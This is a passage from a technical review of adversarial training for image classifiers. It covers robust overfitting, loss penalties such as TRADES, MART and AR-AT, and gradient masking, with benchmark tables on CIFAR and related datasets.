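| Semi-supervised data | 47.1 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 17.2 |

The paper's main table misprints the ℓ2 difference as 55.2 instead of 8.8. An appendix table gives the final ℓ2 error as 51.4% but the difference as 8.8, which is consistent only with a final error of 55.2%. The clean errors in that row come from the same appendix table, so they deserve some caution too.

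None of the other remedies, measured at the end of training, beat early stopping. Weak ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties did not remove the overfitting, and strong ones closed the gap between performance on training and test images only by making the network worse on both. The baseline already included a weight decay of 0.0005, so the ℓ2 row shows the effect of a stronger penalty, not the effect of having none.

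Most remedies helped little when combined with early stopping. The best checkpoints with mixup and the ℓ2 penalty had robust error 0.4 and 0.3 points lower, respectively, than the best one without them, which is less than the half-point standard error of a 10,000-image test set. Only the extra data made a clear difference, lowering the best robust error to 40.2%. The final robust error with extra data is an average over a period in which the error fluctuated within a range of almost ten points, without a clear upward trend.

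Regularisers developed since 2020 do improve on early stopping. In the 2023 comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, the best PGD-AT checkpoint reached 47.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. Nine regularised variants, also at their best checkpoints, reached 49.7% to 51.5%.

### The learning rate and the balance between attacker and learner

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a network can fit its adversarial training set almost perfectly and still be robust on new images. Their proof requires well-separated classes, good-quality data and a small enough perturbation budget. These networks still have a higher robust error than clean error. The proof constructs them directly, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

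Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied a simpler model that approximates very wide networks. In the cases they analysed, unregularised adversarial training generalised worse than standard training, but adversarial training with a suitable amount of regularisation generalised better. This supports early stopping as a remedy, but the result covers only small attacks in regression and doesn't explain why a deep classifier starts to overfit when it does. Researchers still haven't agreed on a cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on particular subsets of the training data, the stability of training and the limits of what networks can represent.

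The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the decline on CIFAR-10, which begins just after the rate drops. Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules, including one that lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs and others that lowered it linearly or along a cosine curve. All of them led to overfitting, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as the one from the sudden drop. When Wang, Li and colleagues never lowered the rate, robust accuracy stayed level to the end of training. When they did lower it, overfitting began immediately, whichever epoch they chose, and a larger drop made it worse.

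Their explanation treats training as a game between an attacker, who alters the images, and a learner, who updates the weights. Suppose the attack adds cat-like patterns to a training photograph of a dog. These patterns are non-robust features, which help to classify ordinary images but which an attacker can change within the budget. At a high learning rate the network can't fit many such images, and the two sides stay in balance. At a low rate it can memorise that this picture, cat-like patterns included, is a dog. It then partly learns that cat-like patterns indicate a dog, and an attacker can use that to make it mistake a real cat for a dog.

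This account predicts that if the attack often made the network classify training images of dogs as cats before the learning rate dropped, it should more often make the network classify test images of cats as dogs afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues found this correlation, which was almost absent when they kept the learning rate constant. They also collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. After epoch 150, the network still got fewer than 25% of them right without a drop, but most of them right with one. This result shows only that the network memorises more at a low learning rate. The correlation is stronger evidence, because a general explanation based on memorisation wouldn't predict which classes get confused.

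The SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues fit this account if overfitting depends on the low learning rate itself rather than on when the rate drops. These runs started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first drop, and overfitted before any drop. However, the account doesn't predict how low the rate must be for overfitting to occur, or which images the network will memorise first.

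Wang, Li and colleagues turned their explanation into a method, ReBAT. It lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\varphi(x')\big).$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, θ the current weights, φ a running average of the weights over training, and λ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence discourages the current network from moving far from the predictions of its own average. A second version, ReBAT++, also trains against a larger budget after the drop. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 are:

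| Method | Clean, best | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.61 | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| Weight averaging alone | 83.50 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| ReBAT | 81.86 | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.71 | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |

Weight averaging alone raised the best robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but robust accuracy then fell by six points by the end of training. ReBAT removed this decline and had about the same clean accuracy as early-stopped PGD-AT. ReBAT++ raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by another 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by three points. On CIFAR-100, ReBAT's robust accuracy was 27.60% at the best checkpoint and 27.29% at the end of training, compared with 24.84% and 19.80% for PGD-AT.

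### Which training images cause the decline

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, looked for the cause of robust overfitting in the training data. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a small perturbation budget showed no robust overfitting, and nearly all of its attacked training images had a small loss. With a budget of 8/255, the network overfitted, and its attacked training images had a mix of small and large losses.

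Yu and colleagues removed images from training according to their loss. The network still overfitted when they removed the large-loss images, but not when they removed the small-loss ones. The result was the same on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 attack and with a wider network. Among the small-loss images, most of the harm came from those whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped. They suggest that the attack on these images has become too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them.

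This result may have another explanation, because removing small-loss images works rather like early stopping applied to one image at a time. Once an image's loss falls into the excluded range, the image no longer affects the weights, so the network can't fit it any more closely. The removal might therefore prevent overfitting whatever the cause. Removal of small-loss images also began at the start of training, while removal of large-loss images began around epoch 100.

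Yu and colleagues used their finding to build MLCAT, a method that raises the loss of small-loss images instead of discarding them. On CIFAR-10, it acts on any image with a loss below 1.5, which means the network gives the true class a probability above about 22%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, where random guessing would give 1%. "Small loss" therefore covers almost every image the network has learned anything about.

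One version of MLCAT multiplies small losses up to the threshold. It had high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, its best checkpoint reached only 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for PGD-AT, so a network can stop overfitting and still be much less robust than one trained with PGD-AT. The other version perturbs the weights to raise the loss on the same images. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.70% at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the last, with clean accuracy of 84.1% at the best checkpoint.

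Dong and colleagues instead attribute robust overfitting to networks memorising images with a large loss, and newer evidence is consistent with this. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 of their ResNet-18 networks misclassified, even at each network's best checkpoint. The more of these images they swapped into the training set, the worse PGD-AT overfitted.

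Hard images could in principle fit both accounts, because they have a large loss at the best checkpoint and a small one after the network has memorised them, and Yu and colleagues found images with this history the most harmful. But in that case, removing the large-loss images around epoch 100 should have prevented the overfitting, and it didn't. Part of the disagreement may arise because one experiment groups images by their current loss and the other by repeated failure across many networks.

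### What changes in the attack and in the network

Adversarial training has no fixed training set, because the attack changes along with the network. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the attacked images become harder to learn from. They used each of a series of checkpoints from a PGD-AT run to attack all the training and test images. For each checkpoint, they then used standard training from random weights to fit a new network to the attacked training images, and tested it on the attacked test images.

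On CIFAR-10, the fresh networks' test error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th, the period in which the original run began to overfit. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, the original run didn't overfit and the fresh networks' error stayed low. Stronger weight decay in the original run reduced both its overfitting and the fresh networks' error.

Tian and Mao trace robust overfitting to what they call local dispersion. To measure it, they started the attack from two random points close to the same image and compared how far apart the results were. This distance grew during training, even though the attacked images moved closer to the originals. They also proved that the error on new images can't be much larger than the error on training images if the dispersion is small enough. The proof doesn't show that a large dispersion causes overfitting, and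 the experiments show only a correlation. Overfitting could also cause the dispersion, because a network that has memorised its training images probably has an irregular decision boundary, which would scatter the attacks. Tian and Mao suspect that the boundary causes the scatter.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, examined the features that the network learns. Some features are useful for more than one class. Wheels, for example, help to tell both cars and trucks from animals. But a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck", which adds to the loss because the picture is labelled only as a car. Early in training, the network reduces its loss by using wheels. Later, they argue, it can reduce the loss further only by relying on features that only cars have.

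To measure this, they calculated how much each feature contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked images, and averaged the contributions over each class. Let C(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the averages for classes i and j, which is high when the two classes rely on the same features. Their measure adds up the positive similarities:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(C(i,j),0\big).$$

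On CIFAR-10, this score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the score fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. It also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 attack, and in a vision transformer. It hardly changed when the network learned from a teacher network's softer labels, and there was little overfitting in that case.

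Wei and colleagues support the argument with a three-class model in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Above a certain budget, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, although some weight on them would make the classifier more robust. This result covers only the end point of training, so it doesn't show that a network first learns the shared features and then drops them, which would explain a late decline.

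The score is also an imperfect guide to robustness. It was 16.7 at epoch 10 and 9.0 at the end of training, yet robust accuracy at epoch 10 was only 36.9%. A network can therefore use fewer shared features and be more robust, presumably because it has improved in other ways. The experiments also didn't change the use of shared features in isolation. Soft labels affect much else in training, so their success could have other causes.

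### Predictions that conflict

The explanations differ most clearly in the effect they predict a stronger attack will have on overfitting. Yu and colleagues found that overfitting became severe as the perturbation budget grew, but they tested budgets only up to 10/255. Wang, Li and colleagues tested up to 20/255 and found that overfitting peaked at around 10/255 and then declined. Wei and colleagues also found a decline, with robust accuracy falling between the best and last checkpoints by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255.

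Both groups can explain the decline, but in different ways. On the game account, a strong enough attacker keeps producing images that the network can't memorise even at a low learning rate. On the shared-feature account, the network learns fewer shared features when the budget is large, so it has fewer to lose later. Consistent with this, the score at the best checkpoint was lower with larger budgets, at 18.9 for 12/255 and 17.5 for 16/255.

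The shared-feature account of Wei and colleagues and the game account predict different results if the training budget is raised above 8/255 when the learning rate drops. The network has already learned its shared features by then, so by the argument of Wei and colleagues a larger budget should make it discard more of them and overfit more. The game account predicts less overfitting, because the attacker grows stronger at the same time as the learner. Wang, Li and colleagues ran this experiment and found less overfitting. With a budget of 12/255 after the drop, the weight-averaged network exceeded 57% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the usual test budget of 8/255. This favours the game account, unless the larger budget somehow preserved the shared features, which could be checked by measuring the similarity score in those runs.

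## Penalising differences between clean and adversarial outputs

Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked version of each training image, so its loss does not directly reward classifying the original image correctly or giving the same answer before and after the attack. Several regularisers add a penalty on the difference between the clean and adversarial outputs. A network can also reduce this penalty by getting worse on the clean image, so it matters which output the penalty changes.

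### How TRADES splits the robust error

The best-known penalty of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. An attack can succeed on an image for either of two reasons. The network may already misclassify the original, or it may get the original right but change its prediction somewhere within the budget. No image belongs to both groups, so

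$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}=R_{\mathrm{clean}}+R_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The last term, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

Both terms count mistakes, and a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so each needs a smooth substitute. Take two classes, with labels y = ±1 and a network that predicts the sign of a score f(x). Let φ be a decreasing, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as the hinge loss max(1 − a, 0). The ordinary training loss φ(f(x)y) stands in for the clean error. For the boundary error, suppose that an allowed change from x to x′ flips the prediction. Then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, their product is negative, and φ of that product is at least 1. The quantity

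$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

is therefore at least 1 for every image that counts towards the boundary error and never below 0 for the rest, so its average can't be smaller than the boundary error. The positive constant λ changes the size of the penalty without affecting this argument.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with cross-entropy. The version in general use has a KL divergence in the second term:

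$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where p(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and β = 1/λ. The proof covers only two classes, and the practical loss also omits a function that converts smooth loss into error. The theory therefore motivates the TRADES loss but gives no guarantee for a trained network.

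A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how β trades clean accuracy for robustness. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attack can push every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has 50% error on both measures, because no attack can change its output. Minimising the TRADES loss gives the perfect classifier as β approaches zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

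The attack used in training also differs from the one in PGD-AT in that it doesn't use the label and maximises the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial outputs. It can't start at x, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10 it then takes ten signed gradient steps of 0.007, within a budget of 0.031. The KL term needs no label, so it can also be used to train on unlabelled images.

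### What raising β does

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with 20-step PGD. Six of the settings show the pattern:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

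As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about 4.2 points between β = 0.1 and β = 1 and 1.1 points between 1 and 5, but only 0.3 over the last step of that range, from 4 to 5. The trade-off also depends on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

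Most later work uses β = 6. With that setting and a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the original PGD-AT network. PGD-AT with early stopping later matched TRADES. A similar method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. In more recent ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 by Wang and colleagues, TRADES scored 0.9 points higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack but 3.3 points lower on clean images.

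### One image under TRADES and PGD-AT

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The KL divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx0.226.$$

The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so at β = 6 the TRADES loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 ≈ 1.46. PGD-AT's loss on the attacked image is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. (For simplicity, both losses use the same attacked image here, though the two attacks would normally find different ones.)

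The gradients are more informative than the losses. The gradient with respect to the true-class logit on the attacked image is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for PGD-AT and 6 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −1.8 for TRADES. Training moves against the gradient, so TRADES pushes this logit up 4.5 times as hard.

However, the KL term also acts on the clean output. Its gradient with respect to the true-class logit on the clean image is +0.161, or +0.97 after multiplication by β, while the cross-entropy contributes only −0.1. The sum is positive, so the update lowers the network's confidence in the right answer on an image it already classifies correctly. For this image, that happens at any β above about 0.62. The calculation assumes that training can move each logit freely, whereas in a real network the same weights produce both outputs. It still shows one way a large β can lower clean accuracy.

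### MART and misclassified images

The smooth version of the boundary error is flawed because it penalises any change in the prediction, even when the network already misclassifies the clean image. Such images count towards the clean error, and the KL term does little to correct them because it falls to zero when the attacked output matches the clean one, whether or not either is right.

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) changes both terms. Wang and colleagues write its loss as

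$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

where λ now plays the part of β and p_y(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the KL term seven times as much weight when that probability is 0.3 as when it is 0.9. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus an extra penalty on the most likely wrong class:

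$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)=-\ln p_y(x')-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big).$$

To see the effect, compare the image above with one that the network misclassifies, giving the true class 0.3 before the attack and 0.1 after it:

| Loss | True class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | True class falls from 0.3 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| MART, λ = 6 | 1.16 | 5.25 |

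The misclassified image's loss is only 1.5 times the other image's under TRADES, but 4.5 times under MART, about the same ratio as under PGD-AT. Most of MART's loss on the misclassified image comes from the boosted cross-entropy, which with two classes is exactly twice the ordinary cross-entropy. The reweighted KL term adds only 0.65.

In the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 where MART's lead over PGD-AT disappeared under AutoAttack, MART's clean accuracy was 77.93%, five points below PGD-AT's. Across the ℓ∞ experiments of Wang and colleagues, MART's largest gain over PGD-AT under AutoAttack was 1.1 points, with a WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

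### Repairs to the KL term

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) examined the gradients of the KL term in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. Let p and z be the probabilities and logits for the clean image, and q and z′ those for the attacked one. Differentiating KL(p‖q) gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_i}=q_i-p_i,\qquad
\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j p_ip_j\big[(z_i-z_j)-(z'_i-z'_j)\big].$$

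In training, the KL divergence is equivalent to the sum of a cross-entropy that updates the attacked output and a weighted squared error that updates the clean one. The gradient on the attacked logits is that of ordinary cross-entropy with the clean output p as a soft label. The gradient on the clean logits is that of a squared error between the clean and attacked gaps for each pair of logits, weighted by p_i p_j.

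The weights shrink as the network becomes more confident. If the clean probability in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the gradient on the clean logit would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, even though the clean and adversarial outputs would be further apart.

In knowledge distillation, a fixed teacher network supplies p, so the squared error produces no gradient. Cui and colleagues removed this asymmetry so that the squared error still affects training. In the example, applying it to the attacked logits too, with the same weights, changes the gradient on the true-class logit from −0.30 to −0.46 before multiplication by β.

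Liu and Ojha (2025) started from a plain squared error in *RegMix*. They built on FGSM-PGK, a fast training method that penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the start and at the end of the attack. The gradient of a squared distance on one output is exactly the negative of its gradient on the other, so the penalty pulls the two together with equal force. RegMix replaces it with KL terms of unequal weight, an idea from mutual learning, in which two networks learn from each other's outputs. Write D(a, b) for the KL divergence with a as the prediction and b as the target, and let S, E and C be the outputs at the start of the attack, at its end and on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 the full penalty is

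$$50\,D(E,S)+20\,D(S,E)+20\,D(E,C).$$

The term with the largest weight treats the starting output as the target for the final one. Gradients still flow through all three outputs, so training can also change the outputs used as targets.

The gains were small under AutoAttack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two unequal KL terms raised robust accuracy from 49.51% to 49.73% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the clean target raised robust accuracy to 49.86% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.43% to 80.08%. Liu and Ojha introduced that term to improve generalisation, but on CIFAR-100 it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.15. On CIFAR-10, the improvement over FGSM-PGK was 1.4 points under 10-step PGD, compared with 0.35 under AutoAttack.

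### Penalties on internal features

A penalty can also compare the features inside the network, before they become class probabilities. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) studied why such penalties tend to lower accuracy. They started with a loss that combines cross-entropy on the attacked image, cross-entropy on the clean image, and the cosine distance between the two images' feature vectors, z′ and z. They found two problems with this loss.

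One is gradient conflict, which means that two losses pull a weight in opposite directions. With the plain feature penalty, more than 40% of the network's parameters had conflicting gradients from the penalty and the classification losses. To locate the source, Waseda and colleagues split the penalty in half:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(z',z)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Dist}(z',\mathrm{sg}(z))+\mathrm{Dist}(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z)\big].$$

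Here sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the enclosed features as constants. The half with sg(z) moves the attacked features towards the clean ones, while the half with sg(z′) degrades the clean features by moving them towards the attacked ones. Training on the sg(z′) half alone produced strong conflict, and training on the other half reduced it. The KL term of TRADES also pulls the clean output towards the attacked one, and Waseda and colleagues report that removing this pull improved TRADES as well. Their remedy removes a path for the gradient, whereas that of Cui and colleagues adds one.

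The other problem involves batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch. Clean and attacked images produce different statistics, so a layer that processes both learns the statistics of the mixture, which suit neither type of image.

Their method, AR-AT, keeps only the helpful half of the penalty and gives clean images their own batch-normalisation layers during training:

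$$a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{aux}}(x),y\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z_{\mathrm{aux}})\big).$$

The networks f and f_aux share all weights except those in the normalisation layers. A small two-layer network, h, predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, which stabilises training. The weight a equals the clean training accuracy of the previous epoch, so training focuses more on attacked images as that accuracy rises. At test time, every image goes through f.

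With fixed loss weights and a penalty on the last layer only, the ResNet-18 results separate the effects of the parts. Similarity here is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Similarity | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
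| Plain feature penalty | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 | 60.23 | 19.66 | 0.00 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 | 61.55 | 20.15 | 0.58 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 | 62.41 | 22.45 | −0.03 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 | 67.04 | 22.25 | 0.40 |
| Both, plus predictor h | 87.23 | 49.30 | not given | 67.64 | 22.42 | not given |

The evidence for the normalisation problem is stronger. Separate normalisation layers improved clean and robust accuracy on both datasets, even though the gradients remained nearly unrelated. On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone removed most of the gradient conflict but made the network slightly worse. Waseda and colleagues explain that dropping half of the penalty lets clean and attacked features move further apart, which makes shared normalisation layers work less well. Once the layers are separate, the stop-gradient helps, mainly on clean images.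 On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2.

Switching the trained CIFAR-10 network to the clean-image layers at test time, with all other weights unchanged, raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but reduced robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%.

Greater similarity between clean and adversarial features is not always better, because a network can achieve it by making all its features alike, which leaves less information for telling the classes apart. The plain penalty produced the highest cosine similarity, 0.9985, compared with 0.9450 for AR-AT.

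The complete AR-AT reached 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost equally robust, at 23.38% and 23.60%, but AR-AT was nearly 13 points more accurate on clean images. Its advantage over PGD-AT is less certain. Waseda and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 42.42% for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, which is close to what others have found at the last checkpoint but more than four points below what they found at the best checkpoint. AR-AT also relies on batch normalisation, so it doesn't transfer directly to vision transformers, which normalise differently.

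These findings may also explain why some distillation methods keep clean accuracy high. LBGAT, for example, trains the robust network to match the clean-image outputs of a separate network that learns only from clean images. This stops the adversarial gradient from reaching the clean branch and gives each branch its own normalisation layers. When Waseda and colleagues used separate networks for the two branches, even the plain feature penalty worked better.

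### Consistency between augmented views

Training code usually crops and flips each image at random. Cons-AT creates two such views of an image, attacks both, and penalises any difference between the two attacked outputs. The idea is that the wrong class towards which an attack pushes a picture reflects something about the picture itself, so it should be the same for every crop. Wang and colleagues write the loss as

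$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\dot x')\,\|\,p(\ddot x')\big),$$

where the dots mark the two views. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, whereas a KL divergence has no upper limit. For the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) it is only 0.063. Because the penalty compares two attacked outputs, it doesn't pull the clean output directly towards an attacked one, as TRADES does.

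On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Cons-AT improved on PGD-AT by 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.0 points in robust accuracy. With WideResNet-28-10, it was slightly worse on both. Wang and colleagues observe that consistency penalties have mainly reduced robust overfitting and done little to improve the best checkpoint.

Their own penalty, DICAR, is part of RAAT and has a different goal. They argue that a network should register a small change to its input, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Ideally, if the full perturbation changes the features by some amount, half the perturbation should change them by half as much. DICAR approximates this by mixing the two attacked views in a random proportion b:

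$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(b\dot x'+(1-b)\ddot x'\big)\,\Big\|\,b\,p(\dot x)+(1-b)\,p(\ddot x)\Big).$$

The prediction on the blended attacked image should match the same blend of the two clean predictions. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly. When b = 1, only one view remains, and DICAR becomes the TRADES penalty with JS in place of KL. This case matters because Wang and colleagues draw b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1.

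They support DICAR with a theorem which states that, for a squared loss and a vanishing budget, the penalty equals

$$\left(\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\hat\lambda-\hat\lambda^{k}}{k!}\,\mathrm{vec}\big[\partial^k f(x)\big]^{\top}\Delta^{\otimes k}+O\big(\|\Delta\|_2^K\big)\right)^{2}.$$

Here λ̂ is the share of the second view, ∂ᵏf collects the network's k-th derivatives, and Δ^{⊗k} contains every product of k entries of Δ. Wang and colleagues describe this as regularising derivatives of all orders, but the sum starts at k = 2. The penalty therefore discourages curvature but doesn't affect a linear function, however steep. The theorem defines Δ as the adversarial perturbation, while the proof derives the expansion from the difference between the two views. That difference doesn't shrink with the budget, and a flip or a shifted crop can make it large. The proof also requires the network to have derivatives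 of every order, which ReLU networks don't. The formula is best read as an intuition for why DICAR might smooth the network.

RAAT combines DICAR with weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. In a CIFAR-10 ablation, each change alone improved both clean and robust accuracy, and combining them improved both further. Wang and colleagues show these results only in a plot, without numerical values, so how much DICAR contributed by itself is unclear. With ResNet-18, RAAT improved on PGD-AT by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in robust accuracy. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, which already includes weight averaging, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

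Wang and colleagues also tried RAAT with MART's two terms. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points under 10-step PGD but fell by 0.4 under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy dropped by four points.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

Training can reduce a penalty on output differences by making the network robust or by making its gradients useless to the training attack, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial logit pairing, an older method that penalised the distance between clean and attacked logits, fell out of use because it could mask gradients. Zhang and colleagues had argued that TRADES differs from logit pairing because it uses a different attack and a loss with theoretical support.

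Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES can have the same problem. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. These are two of the resulting networks:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
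| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Choosing between the networks by clean accuracy and robustness to PGD would favour the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the unstable network far more often than PGD did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

To find the conditions, Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, they counted these unstable runs out of ten:

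| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helped in some cases. With β = 3 and batch size 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. The number of classes also mattered. With β = 3 and batch size 256, none of the six CIFAR-10 runs masked gradients, but all three Tiny-ImageNet runs did. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most papers do, prevented gradient masking in all three runs with β = 3, but not with β = 1, where average accuracy was 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

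Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for any task with more than two classes. Their counts suggest a narrower warning, because training at the usual β = 6 was almost always stable. The risk is greatest when researchers lower β to recover clean accuracy and check the result only with PGD. Zhang and colleagues relied on PGD in their CIFAR-10 sweep, so their robust accuracies at low β could be too high. However, masking was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1.

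The training records suggest that the KL term causes the masking. In the run examined most closely, its gradient spiked in epoch 102, just as masking began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy stayed steady. Around the same time, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the attack had stopped working. It is less clear why a smaller β, which weakens the KL term, makes masking more likely.

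To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an ℓ∞ budget it equals

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle,$$

where g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′. The expression is zero when the attack has used the whole budget in the direction of the gradient, or when the gradient is zero. A large value means that the attack stopped at a point where the loss could still rise steeply. In the unstable run, FOSC jumped while PGD accuracy barely moved.

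Some runs recovered without help. Clean training accuracy dipped, FOSC fell almost to zero in the same epoch, and the masking disappeared. Li and colleagues think a difficult batch caused one large weight update, which moved the network out of the bad region. Their fix deliberately produces the same effect. If FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next one. They also never save a checkpoint with FOSC above the threshold.

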